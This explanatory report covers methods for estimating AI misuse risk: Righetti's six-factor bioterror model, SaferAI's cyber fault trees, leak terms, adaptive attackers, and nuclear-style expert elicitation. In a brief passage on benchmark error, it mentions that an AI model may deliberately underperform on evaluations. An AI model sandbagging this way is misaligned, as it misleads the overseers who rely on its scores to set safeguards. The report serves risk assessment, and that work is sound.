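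Righetti's reasons differ from SaferAI's. There have been too few biological attacks to pick out the common ones, so he looks for severe outcomes and for attackers whom AI could help a lot. He chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other biological attacks, and very small groups because they are among the least capable attackers today. The scenario is therefore a good place to look for uplift, but it may not be where most of the risk lies. States, for instance, may gain less from AI but start with far greater resources.

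Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with the capabilities he considers. That follows only if the estimate for his own scenario is not too high. Leaving out other scenarios lowers the estimate, but a mistaken assumption within his scenario could raise it by more. For example, if lack of hands-on skill stops far more people than he assumes, the true total could be below his figure.

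Other researchers think such lists are too short. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that published AI risk scenarios tend to cover one domain each, and usually only part of the chain that leads to harm. Several of these researchers also worked on SaferAI's method, so they are partly criticizing their own field's progress.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a wider search that starts from what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm. They warn against assessing only the hazards that people commonly mention. Murray and colleagues object that this method, though systematic, can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the work manageable partly by placing risks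 in broad bands instead of estimating exact probabilities. An assessor with limited time may have to choose between examining many pathways roughly and a few in detail.

### The leak term

Even a long list leaves something out. A causal model can allow for this with a *leak term*, a probability that the outcome happens by a route the model doesn't represent. Suppose an attacker can try two listed routes independently, with chances of success *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the leak is *λ*. The attack fails only if both listed routes fail and nothing unlisted works, so

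P(success) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the two listed routes have chances of 2 and 3 per cent, the total chance of harm is 4.9 per cent. Including a leak of 5 per cent, which is the chance of harm through an unlisted route, raises the total to 9.7 per cent.

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that the term is important and don't claim to have included every path to success. They also set it to zero for "and" gates, where an attacker has to complete every step. A leak there would represent people who succeed without a step that the model treats as essential. Such a leak matters when experts disagree about which steps are essential, as they do about hands-on skill in biology.

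Leaving out the leak always lowers the estimated risk, but how the omission changes the estimate of the risk that AI adds depends on which pathways are missing. The table uses invented figures for a single listed pathway, which succeeds 1 per cent of the time without AI and 2 per cent with it.

| Leak term | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 |
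| 5% with or without AI | 5.95% | 6.90% | 0.95 |
| 5% without AI, 10% with AI | 5.95% | 11.80% | 5.85 |

If AI has no effect on the missing routes, the estimated increase in risk is nearly the same with or without a leak term. Without one, however, the ratio is misleading, because AI appears to double a risk that it really raises by about a sixth. If AI makes the missing routes easier, a model without a leak term misses most of the increase. Choosing historically common scenarios tends to leave out the routes that AI might open up, so this choice and the lack of a leak term can bias an estimate of AI's effect in the same direction.

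The value of the leak is hard to choose because there is little data on routes that nobody has thought of. In a model of very rare attacks, an arbitrary 5 per cent could easily outweigh everything else. Where data is inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map the possible sequences and stating the limits of knowledge. They said analysts should not be pressed to put numbers on things that can't be quantified, except as bounds. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest leaving an ample buffer for unknown risks, similar to the engineers' safety margin.

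### Attackers who change their plans

Unlike a faulty pump in a reactor, an attacker can study a defence and look for a way round it. GAO notes that reactor analysts sometimes left out sabotage on purpose, because they couldn't predict how often it would happen or because they assumed it could do no more damage than the accidents they had already included. Misuse assessors can't leave out deliberate attacks, because those are what they study.

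The main objection to using these trees for deliberate attacks came from a dispute about bioterrorism. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies criticised a government assessment that used a large event tree with fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices. The committee wanted models that treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch a country's defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. Brown and Cox argued in 2011 that attackers may also know things defenders don't. An attacker who has tested a method and found that it works is much more likely to use it, so even well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities if they don't know about the test.

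An invented example shows why this matters for safeguards. Suppose 60 per cent of attackers use method A, which works half the time, and the rest use method B, which works 40 per cent of the time, so 46 per cent of attacks succeed overall. A new safeguard cuts A's success rate to 5 per cent. If the assessor keeps the old shares, the overall rate falls to 19 per cent, but if everyone switches to B, it falls only to 40 per cent. In that case, the assessor would credit the safeguard with removing more than half of the risk when it had removed about an eighth. An AI company could make this mistake by assuming that people whose requests its model refuses would give up, when they could turn to another model.

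SaferAI's models leave out some of this behaviour. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, and they concede that trees are "less good at handling feedback". They place pieces of trees inside a Bayesian network, a diagram that can represent how some probabilities depend on others. They also ask experts how AI would change the number of attackers. They expect more people to try when success is more likely, but their models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They consider a fixed model appropriate because it covers only a year and data is scarce.

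One reply to the objection is that the probabilities in a tree can express the assessor's uncertainty about an attacker's deliberate choice, rather than imply that attackers choose at random. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" in this sense. This reply doesn't answer Brown and Cox's point about private information. It also doesn't justify keeping the same probabilities after a defence changes, though an assessor can ask the experts for new probabilities for each proposed safeguard.

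Another reply is that models of intelligent attackers need information that is also scarce. The assessor has to specify what attackers want, what they know and which options they have considered, and experts disagree about all of these. Real attackers may also choose badly. Ezell and colleagues, who discussed the National Academies' criticism in 2010, thought no single method was likely to be enough for assessing terrorism risk. Drawing on this literature, Righetti advises assessors to keep the model simple enough for others to inspect, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and include a representative range of expert opinion. These steps make it easier to spot bad assumptions about attackers, who remain just as hard to predict.

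The objection is weaker for technical steps. Whether a cell culture survives doesn't depend on what the attacker believes about the defences, so an assessor can reasonably use a tree for those steps and treat the choice of target or method separately. AI agents make the two harder to separate. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fault trees can be inadequate when the AI system itself finds new ways for things to go wrong. An agent that meets an obstacle during a cyber attack may try a route that neither the assessor nor the person using it had considered.

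## Turning a pathway into a number

Once assessors have settled on a pathway, they can estimate each step and combine the estimates. The structure of the calculation determines which quantities are included and how they combine, and the values are the numbers entered for those quantities. Righetti's model of biological attacks and SaferAI's models of cyber attacks set out both in enough detail to show where a dispute about the pathway affects the calculation.

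### Six factors for a biological attack

Righetti calculates expected deaths per year as a product of six factors:

A × L × O × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to equip a laboratory. *L* is the share of them who could produce a virus of a given complexity in a working laboratory. *O* is the share of those who could also handle practical problems such as getting materials and avoiding the police. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

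The table gives his central values for three groups of people. An arrow marks a value he changes when he adds AI. "Science graduates" have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Factor | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
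| O: practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: growth into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(Righetti's summary tables label *O* as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his arithmetic treats it as a success rate.)

Some of these values, such as the number of degrees that universities award, rest on good data, but *R* does not. Righetti estimated a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year from past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He estimated 0.1 from known attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he guessed might be about as common as attempts to start an epidemic. Some forecasters gave figures as high as 100. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

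The dispute about tacit knowledge affects the value of *L*. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. The model therefore gives *L* a range of 0.1 to 4 per cent for science graduates. Someone who thinks materials are the main obstacle can choose a low *O*, and someone who thinks hardly anyone wants to do this can choose a low *R*. The same formula can therefore represent several rival explanations, as long as they differ only in which factor is small.

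Most of the baseline risk in Righetti's estimate comes from trained biologists. He puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35 per cent from people with doctorates, 0.1 per cent from science graduates and 0.05 per cent from everyone else. The 150,000 people with doctorates account for more of the risk than the other 220 million people because he assumes they are much more likely to succeed and at least ten times as likely to try.

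### A threshold set by a trial

To account for AI, Righetti supposes that future systems pass two tests. The first is an uplift trial in which 100 science graduates spend three months trying to produce a virus. They start from scratch in a basic laboratory, with $100,000 to spend. One group has the internet and AI from about 2023, and the other has the internet and the best current models, which don't refuse requests. The threshold is a success rate 10 percentage points higher in the second group, at 11 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

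With 50 people in each group, that would mean five or six successes in the AI group and one or none in the other. If six people would have succeeded with or without AI, a random split would still put at least five of them in the AI group about 10 per cent of the time. Righetti addresses this by assuming that a second team repeats the result. The Active Site trial did not come close to the threshold, although its participants did the tasks separately and had all the materials on hand.

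In the second test, science graduates have two weeks to write a plan for an attack using AI. To meet the threshold, the plans must average 7 out of 9 when scored by a panel appointed by the US national security community. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

Passing the second test changes nothing in the formula, because Righetti assumes that two effects on *O* cancel out. He expects AI to help with the practical side, but he also expects the people who get that far to be less able on average, because less talented people would also get through the laboratory work. Of the five arrows in the table, only the rise from 1 to 11 per cent comes from a trial result. The others are his judgement of what else would happen if a trial came out that way.

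| | Baseline | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make the virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

These figures come from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The ranges in brackets cover the middle 90 per cent of the results. The figures are for a case where nobody has added safeguards.

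A reader who multiplies the central values won't get Righetti's answers. For instance, the baseline chances of attack for the three groups add up to 0.5 per cent a year, but the combined figure is 1 per cent. The combined figure is higher because each group has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its central value suggests, and with three groups it is more likely that at least one is.

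A figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year can also mislead, because nearly every year would have no deaths from this cause and a very rare one might have millions. Righetti values the increase of 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. The scenario only raises the inputs, so the chance must rise even though its two ranges overlap a good deal. The same uncertain factors, especially *R*, raise or lower both figures together. Righetti estimates the increase at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10.

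### Knowing that AI helps without knowing how

Righetti argues that an assessor doesn't need to say how an AI system would reach the threshold, whether by coaching people through a headset or just by writing very detailed instructions. The risk estimate depends on whether more people succeed and whether they could have done so with other tools.

This is a sensible way to avoid the argument about tacit knowledge. If 11 per cent of science graduates succeeded in the trial, experts could still disagree about whether text can convey hands-on skill without changing the number in the formula.

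The mechanism matters again, though, when the assessor applies the result to people who were not in the trial. Righetti assumes that AI good enough to pass would also double the success rate of people with doctorates. But the trial result doesn't show how the AI helped. It might do almost nothing for people with doctorates if it mainly corrected beginners' handling mistakes, or help them more than it helped the beginners if it diagnosed obscure failures.

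Real attackers can also give up. Righetti estimates that, of the people who put a month's work into such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8 per cent after a year. According to the forecasts he collected, 63 per cent of the successes among science graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. He used his dropout estimates to estimate today's success rates, but he puts the trial's 11 per cent into the formula without adjusting it, even though the participants have three months set aside and a financial reward for succeeding.

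If AI only makes each month more productive, many attackers would still quit before they saw the benefit, and 11 per cent is probably too high. But early successes might persuade people to continue, and those who work longer than three months might do much better than the participants did, in which case 11 per cent could be too low. An assessor can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low without some idea of how the AI helps people.

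Safeguards raise the same problem. Removing detailed instructions from a model's training data might greatly reduce one kind of help but do very little against live advice based on photographs. A company can use Righetti's threshold to determine that it needs safeguards, but not which ones would lower the estimated risk.

### Four factors for a cyber attack

SaferAI's cyber models have a similar form. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from each type of attack as

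attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The separate factors can represent several of the rival theories about AI and cyber attacks. If AI enables novices to carry out attacks, the number of attackers rises. If it speeds up attackers' work, the number of attempts rises. If it makes attackers more skilled, the chance of success rises.

Most of the detail is in the chance of success. SaferAI breaks an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and joins the steps with logical gates like those in a fault tree. An AND gate joins steps that must all succeed:

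P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An OR gate joins alternatives when the attacker can try all of them and needs only one to work:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

SaferAI also has a CHOICE gate, for alternatives where trying one rules out the others. Suppose two steps have chances of 50 and 40 per cent (invented figures). An AND gate gives 20 per cent and an OR gate gives 70 per cent. A CHOICE gate gives between 40 and 50 per cent, depending on which option the attacker picks.

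To account for AI, SaferAI links each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws. Experts look at a task, suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, and estimate, for example, how likely an attacker using that system is to complete a given step. They do this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, and SaferAI can then fill in the values between them, as Murray and colleagues explain in their paper on the method. When a new model comes out, an assessor can use its benchmark score to read off the corresponding risk without going back to the experts.

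That convenience depends on the benchmark being relevant to the step. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so it used hacking tasks for that step too. Yet of all the scenarios, phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from the AI of the time. The explanation given is that AI can write personalised emails and collect information about targets, which neither benchmark measures.

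### Seven scenarios out of nine

Murray and colleagues ran the models for the best AI systems of October 2025. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with AI than without it. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. When they assumed an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks, the estimated damage was even higher. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimate based on that assumption may be the better guide to the present.

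Expected damage fell in the two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the fall reflected the view that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest was an artefact of the estimates. SaferAI's estimators often gave narrower and more even ranges for the uplifted values than for the baseline values, which lowers an average even when the typical case gets worse.

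Suppose, for example, that nine attacks in ten cost the victim $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, so the average is $10.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI doubles the usual damage, but forgets the rare disaster, will answer $2 million. That is about four-fifths below the original average, even though the estimator believes AI makes attacks worse. The two exceptions are therefore poor evidence that AI does not help these attackers. The same habit lowered individual factors in several of the other scenarios, so the estimated uplift there may be too low as well.

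Nine cyber security experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were usually within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts estimated a far larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

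Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The finding of an increase in seven out of nine scenarios is easier to defend than the size of any one increase, but in most of the scenarios it still depends on one language model's estimates.

### Costs instead of probabilities

A Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), measures AI's help in a different unit, the resources it saves an attacker. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the team used more than 12,000 real cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyber attacks to choose representative types of attack. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, meaning any step that takes at least 10 per cent of the resources the whole attack needs. The last stage is to measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for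 those steps.

The total effort an attack takes is the sum of the effort for each step, whereas estimating its chance of success means multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If a step takes 60 of the 100 hours in an attack and AI halves that time, the attack takes 70 hours. If AI removes a step that took 5 hours, the attack still takes 95. The method therefore focuses on the steps that take up most of an attacker's effort, without anyone having to guess how often each step succeeds.

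Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift. They prefer probabilities because "cost" covers time, money and knowledge, which someone has to convert into a common unit. The assessor also can't predict from a fall in cost how many more attacks will follow, or against whom, without a theory of how attackers respond to lower costs, and experts disagree about this. Measuring uplift by cost would probably suit biology less well, because if a lone attacker can't acquire some laboratory skill however much time and money they spend, there is no cost for AI to reduce.

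GovAI's study of computer worms, by Halstead and Righetti (2025), is closer to the biological model. Murray and colleagues group the two together because both start from a hypothetical test result and estimate how much more likely a catastrophe would become. SaferAI mostly chose familiar types of attack, so it could set its baselines from past incidents. Studies of catastrophes that have rarely or never happened must rely more on judgement, even for the baseline.

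### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose 1 person in 100 could do the laboratory work and 20 in 100 could manage the practical side. If the two abilities are unrelated, 2 people in 1,000 have both. But if everyone who can do the laboratory work can also manage the practical side, 10 in 1,000 have both.

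Righetti therefore tried to estimate *O* only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, who are likely to be unusually able or determined. He thought about 20 per cent of novices in general would manage the practical side, and he raised the figure for this group. It is unclear how far he raised it, since his text gives 50 per cent and his tables give 26 or 33. One of his reviewers found the two factors "too intertwined" to separate. Righetti also warned the reviewers that multiplying many estimates tends to produce too low a number, because people forget to make this sort of adjustment.

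Willingness may depend on ability too. Someone who expects to fail after a year of work is less likely to start, so a better chance of success could raise *R* as well as *L*. Righetti doesn't build this link into the formula, but doubles *R* by hand for people without doctorates. His tests suggest that the link matters a lot. Raising laboratory success among science graduates to 10 per cent, with everything else at baseline, gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising their *R* alone to 1 per million gives fewer than 33,000. Making both changes gives more than 100,000.

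In SaferAI's models, the experts estimate the chance of each required step assuming the previous one succeeded, so the AND gates allow for some dependence. The OR gates treat the alternatives as independent. Suppose attackers have two ways in, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the two are independent, at least one works 75 per cent of the time. But if success depends on skill, so that half the attackers would succeed both ways and the other half neither way, the true figure is 50 per cent. Ignoring a shared cause therefore makes the estimate at an OR gate too high. At an AND gate, where both attempts must succeed, it would make the estimate too low, because multiplying the two chances gives 25 per cent when the true figure is still 50. An assessor can't assume that the error overstates the risk without checking how the tree combines its steps.

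An error in the benchmark score can affect the whole calculation. Murray and colleagues point out that evaluators may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Either would lower the score, which feeds into factors throughout SaferAI's risk models, so those factors would all be too low. If the probabilities of five required steps were each a fifth too low, their product would be about a third of what it should be.

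### One structure for everyone

The ranges in both studies come from uncertainty about the values entered into each model. Righetti's eleven reviewers could put their own numbers into his formula, and their medians came out close to his. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, draws a set of values from that expert's ranges, and repeats. But within each study, everyone's numbers go through the same structure. In reactor-safety terms, the ranges cover parameter uncertainty, but they cover structural uncertainty only where a rival theory of how the harm would occur fits inside one of the factors.

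SaferAI ran a small test of whether experts notice mistakes. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cyber security expert for review. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and only wrong values. A missing route, or an AND gate that should have been an OR, might be harder to spot because no number would look odd.

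Averaging can hide a structural doubt even when that doubt has its own number. Righetti builds *E* from three rough estimates: a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. Their product is 16 per cent, which he rounds to 20. Unlike the other two, the first estimate expresses doubt about a fact of biology that is the same for every attacker.

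If known designs can cause an epidemic, the other two estimates put *E* at 40 per cent. If they can't, *E* is close to zero until someone discovers one that can. The forecasters Righetti surveyed tended to cluster at one extreme or the other. His figure of 20 per cent is a reasonable average for calculating expected deaths, but it describes neither possibility, and his range of 10 to 40 per cent excludes the second. Averaging the two fault trees for the pumps creates the same problem. A reader who saw only the final range would not learn that answering one scientific question could double the estimate or remove most of it.

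Murray and colleagues warn that when a pathway is divided into narrow steps, experts estimating the same step may each picture a different mechanism, and their combined estimates may then describe no coherent attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack consists of getting into a network and then taking control of it. One expert pictures a stolen password, which makes entry easy (80 per cent) and control hard (10 per cent). Another pictures a flaw in a central server, which makes entry hard (10 per cent) and control easy (80 per cent). Both give the attack an 8 per cent chance of success. Averaging their answers step by step gives 45 per cent for each step and about 20 per cent for the whole attack, which neither expert believes.

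SaferAI's simulation avoids this error because each run uses one expert's values throughout, so it would return 8 per cent here. But its output would also show the experts agreeing, even though they had described two different attacks that call for different defences.

Agreement on a single step can be just as misleading. Two experts might both accept that AI would raise science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 per cent, one believing that it supplies missing facts and the other that it corrects their mistakes at the bench. They would still expect different things from the next model and want to test it in different ways.

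Asking about the whole attack instead of its steps removes some of this confusion because everyone estimates the same outcome, but nobody can see which step most affects the answer. Righetti asked his reviewers for both. After estimating the six factors, they saw the formula's result and could give a different final figure, which several did. A difference between a reviewer's two figures is a sign that the formula doesn't match how that person thinks the harm would happen, but it doesn't show what formula they would have used instead.

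## Asking experts who hold different theories

An assessor can ask a reviewer which formula they would have preferred. Reactor analysts have worked on how to ask such questions since the 1980s, using *structured expert elicitation*, a fixed procedure for getting probability estimates from experts and combining them. Their early attempts went wrong in ways that matter for surveys about AI.

### The NUREG-1150 panels

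In the late 1980s the NRC studied severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, in a project known as NUREG-1150. Some of its questions concerned events that nobody had observed, such as whether molten fuel would melt through the steel liner of a containment building. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe the procedure the project developed after earlier criticism. Analysts chose experts with diverse opinions, wrote a precise statement of each question and trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them before giving probabilities. The analysts then combined the answers, and the panel reviewed the result.

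*The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) adds that the panels met twice, with about eight weeks of study in between. People with a stake in the outcome could give evidence but not sit on a panel. For example, an employee of a pump manufacturer told one panel how a pump performed under severe stress, and the panel decided how much of this to believe. Staff of AI companies are in a similar position, since they know their models well and have a stake in the answer.

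Winkler and colleagues recommend checking whether an imagined clairvoyant could answer each question without asking for more information. "Will AI help novices build biological weapons?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which novices, how much help, and compared with what. Winkler and colleagues also advise asking about the extremes of a range before the middle, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

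Experts can agree on one answer as a panel, or each can answer separately. A panel's answer needs no combining, but a forceful member may dominate the discussion. Separate answers preserve more of the uncertainty and each expert's reasons, but someone has to combine them, and the result can depend heavily on the method. If one expert says 10 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent (invented figures), the ordinary average is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean is 1 per cent.

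### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Two large studies in the 1980s estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, did the other. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, and scientists disagree about what causes them. Livermore questioned experts individually about where earthquakes start and how strongly they shake the ground. EPRI grouped its earthquake experts into teams and had its own analysts combine models of the shaking.

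*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies gave significantly different mean estimates for most sites, although their medians were much closer. The computer programs gave similar results from identical inputs, so they did not cause the difference. But Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to one expert's answers about ground shaking.

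One expert can have a large influence on the mean. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at a site. Four of them say 1, 1, 2 and 2 in 100,000, and the fifth says 100 in 100,000. The median is 2 in 100,000, but the mean is about 21, more than ten times what four of the experts believe and about a fifth of what the other believes. Estimates of AI misuse risk also vary by factors of ten or more, so their means have the same weakness.

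Livermore later questioned its experts again to better estimate their uncertainty, and the NRC published updated results for 69 plant sites. Budnitz and colleagues write that nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation for the original difference. They were members of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy had set up to recommend a better method. The committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were in how studies used their experts rather than in the earth science.

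### What SSHAC asks of experts

SSHAC separates roles that earlier studies had mixed together. An expert may act as a *proponent*, who explains and defends one theory. As an *evaluator*, the same expert must judge all the credible theories, including rivals to their own. As an *integrator*, the expert estimates how belief is spread across the whole informed technical community. A facilitator runs the discussions and is responsible for the final result.

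SSHAC hopes experts will agree that the final distribution fairly represents the range of informed opinion. This is much easier than agreeing on which theory is right, or even on a probability, and the procedure requires neither. At SSHAC's workshops on ground shaking, experts still disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. But they gave very similar weights when they could spread them across all the models, so some of the apparent disagreement had come from making them choose one.

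This might also work for AI misuse. An expert who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle may still give some weight to the view that good instructions are enough. But misuse experts share far less evidence than the earthquake experts, who could compare their models with recorded earthquakes.

The facilitator has to find out whether a disagreement is real or just a matter of wording. Budnitz and colleagues suggest that listeners should be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they accept it. They also advise discussing the structure of the rival theories before discussing any numbers. Both steps would suit the dispute about tacit knowledge, because the two sides use the term differently.

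The committee's treatment of outliers is more controversial. It defines an outlier as someone whose interpretation differs greatly from the rest of the panel's and who can't support it with good data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could strike throughout the north-western United States. Such a person makes up a fifth of a panel of five, but may admit that only one in a hundred specialists holds the view. In that case, Budnitz and colleagues would give the view a weight of about one in a hundred. In the invented example above, this would cut the mean from about 21 to about 2.5 in 100,000.

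That solution relies on knowing who belongs to the community. For biological misuse, it might include virologists, historians of weapons programmes, intelligence analysts and people who test AI models, and the result could depend on how many of each the assessor counted. Outliers are also hard to define, because some of the people who know most about attackers can't reveal their evidence. A well-informed intelligence analyst could look the same as someone with an unsupported opinion.

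Under the NRC's current guidelines, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), a study should instead capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. Most recent studies use a version of the process with three workshops. A small team reviews the data at the first, and proponents of rival models debate them at the second. The team then builds its own model and defends a draft at the third. A separate panel of reviewers follows the whole project.

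The team must justify the weight it gives each theory. It should leave out theories it considers indefensible rather than give them a small weight to seem inclusive. It may also need to add possibilities that nobody has published, since existing models may not cover the full range.

The guidelines also warn that experts may steer towards a number they already have in mind, such as the level of shaking a plant's design can withstand. Some projects therefore showed early results only as ratios to a reference case. Experts advising an AI company could face the same temptation if they knew which estimate would trigger expensive safeguards.

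This process is expensive. Budnitz and colleagues mention budgets of a million dollars or more for the most important studies. The NRC also concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so confidence in the result has to come from how the team worked and from the reviewers' approval.

### Putting rival theories on a logic tree

Earthquake analysts record the weights in a *logic tree*. It looks like an event tree, but its branches stand for theories or values that might be correct rather than events that might happen. Each branch's weight is the analysts' degree of belief in it, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. The analysts multiply the weights along a complete path to get its weight, then calculate the risk as if everything on that path were true.

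Suppose experts disagree about whether written instructions are enough for a novice to do some laboratory work, and about how hard the materials are to get. They give a weight of 0.3 to instructions being enough (10 per cent of attackers then succeed at the laboratory work) and 0.7 to hands-on skill also being necessary (0.1 per cent succeed). They give a weight of 0.6 to materials being easy to get (80 per cent of attackers get them) and 0.4 to materials being harder to get (40 per cent do). These figures are invented.

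| Laboratory work | Materials | Weight | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions are enough | Easy | 0.18 | 8% |
| Instructions are enough | Harder | 0.12 | 4% |
| Hands-on skill needed | Easy | 0.42 | 0.08% |
| Hands-on skill needed | Harder | 0.28 | 0.04% |

The weighted average is about 2 per cent, although the experts put a weight of 0.7 on the true figure being below 0.1 per cent. A report that included the tree would make this clear and show which dispute matters more. Establishing whether instructions are enough would change the estimate to either 6.4 or 0.064 per cent, a hundredfold difference, whereas settling the question about materials would make only a twofold difference.

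A logic tree works best when exactly one branch at each fork can be true. But in AI misuse, instructions might be enough for some tasks and not for others. Earthquake experts faced a similar problem, and many wanted the weights on their models to vary with the size and distance of the earthquake. A logic tree also has no branch for a theory that nobody has proposed.

No published assessment of AI misuse seems to have weighted rival theories of the harm in this way or followed the SSHAC procedure.

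### Weighting experts by their record

SSHAC is designed to create conditions in which experts deserve equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. These are questions from their field to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't, and experts answer them along with the real questions. For each quantity, they usually give a low, middle and high value, chosen to leave a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.

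Cooke scores each expert in two ways. The *calibration* score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by chance. The *information* score, *I*, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two, as long as calibration reaches a minimum level:

weight ∝ C × I if C is at least the minimum, and 0 otherwise

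With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true answer about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times will get almost no weight, however eminent they are. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the answer will not get a high weight either.

The main argument for Cooke's method is that it weights experts by a test others can check rather than by reputation. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared it with equal weighting on 33 studies, using some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 on a score that combined calibration with information. The improvement came from narrower ranges, though, and the equally weighted answers were better calibrated on the test questions. An assessor mainly worried about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

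The bigger problem for AI misuse is finding suitable seed questions. Nobody can test experts on past AI-assisted epidemics, and someone who predicts laboratory results well may know little about terrorists' intentions. Cooke's method also weights the experts rather than the theories they dispute. If the only two experts who stress tacit knowledge happened to do badly on the test, their theory could drop out of the combined estimate even if nobody had argued against it.

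No published AI misuse assessment seems to have used Cooke's weights, but Parry and colleagues did something similar with their survey about the Active Site trial. They ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions whose answers had become known, and analysed the top fifth separately. This group included ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, but no virologists. The group's median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents.

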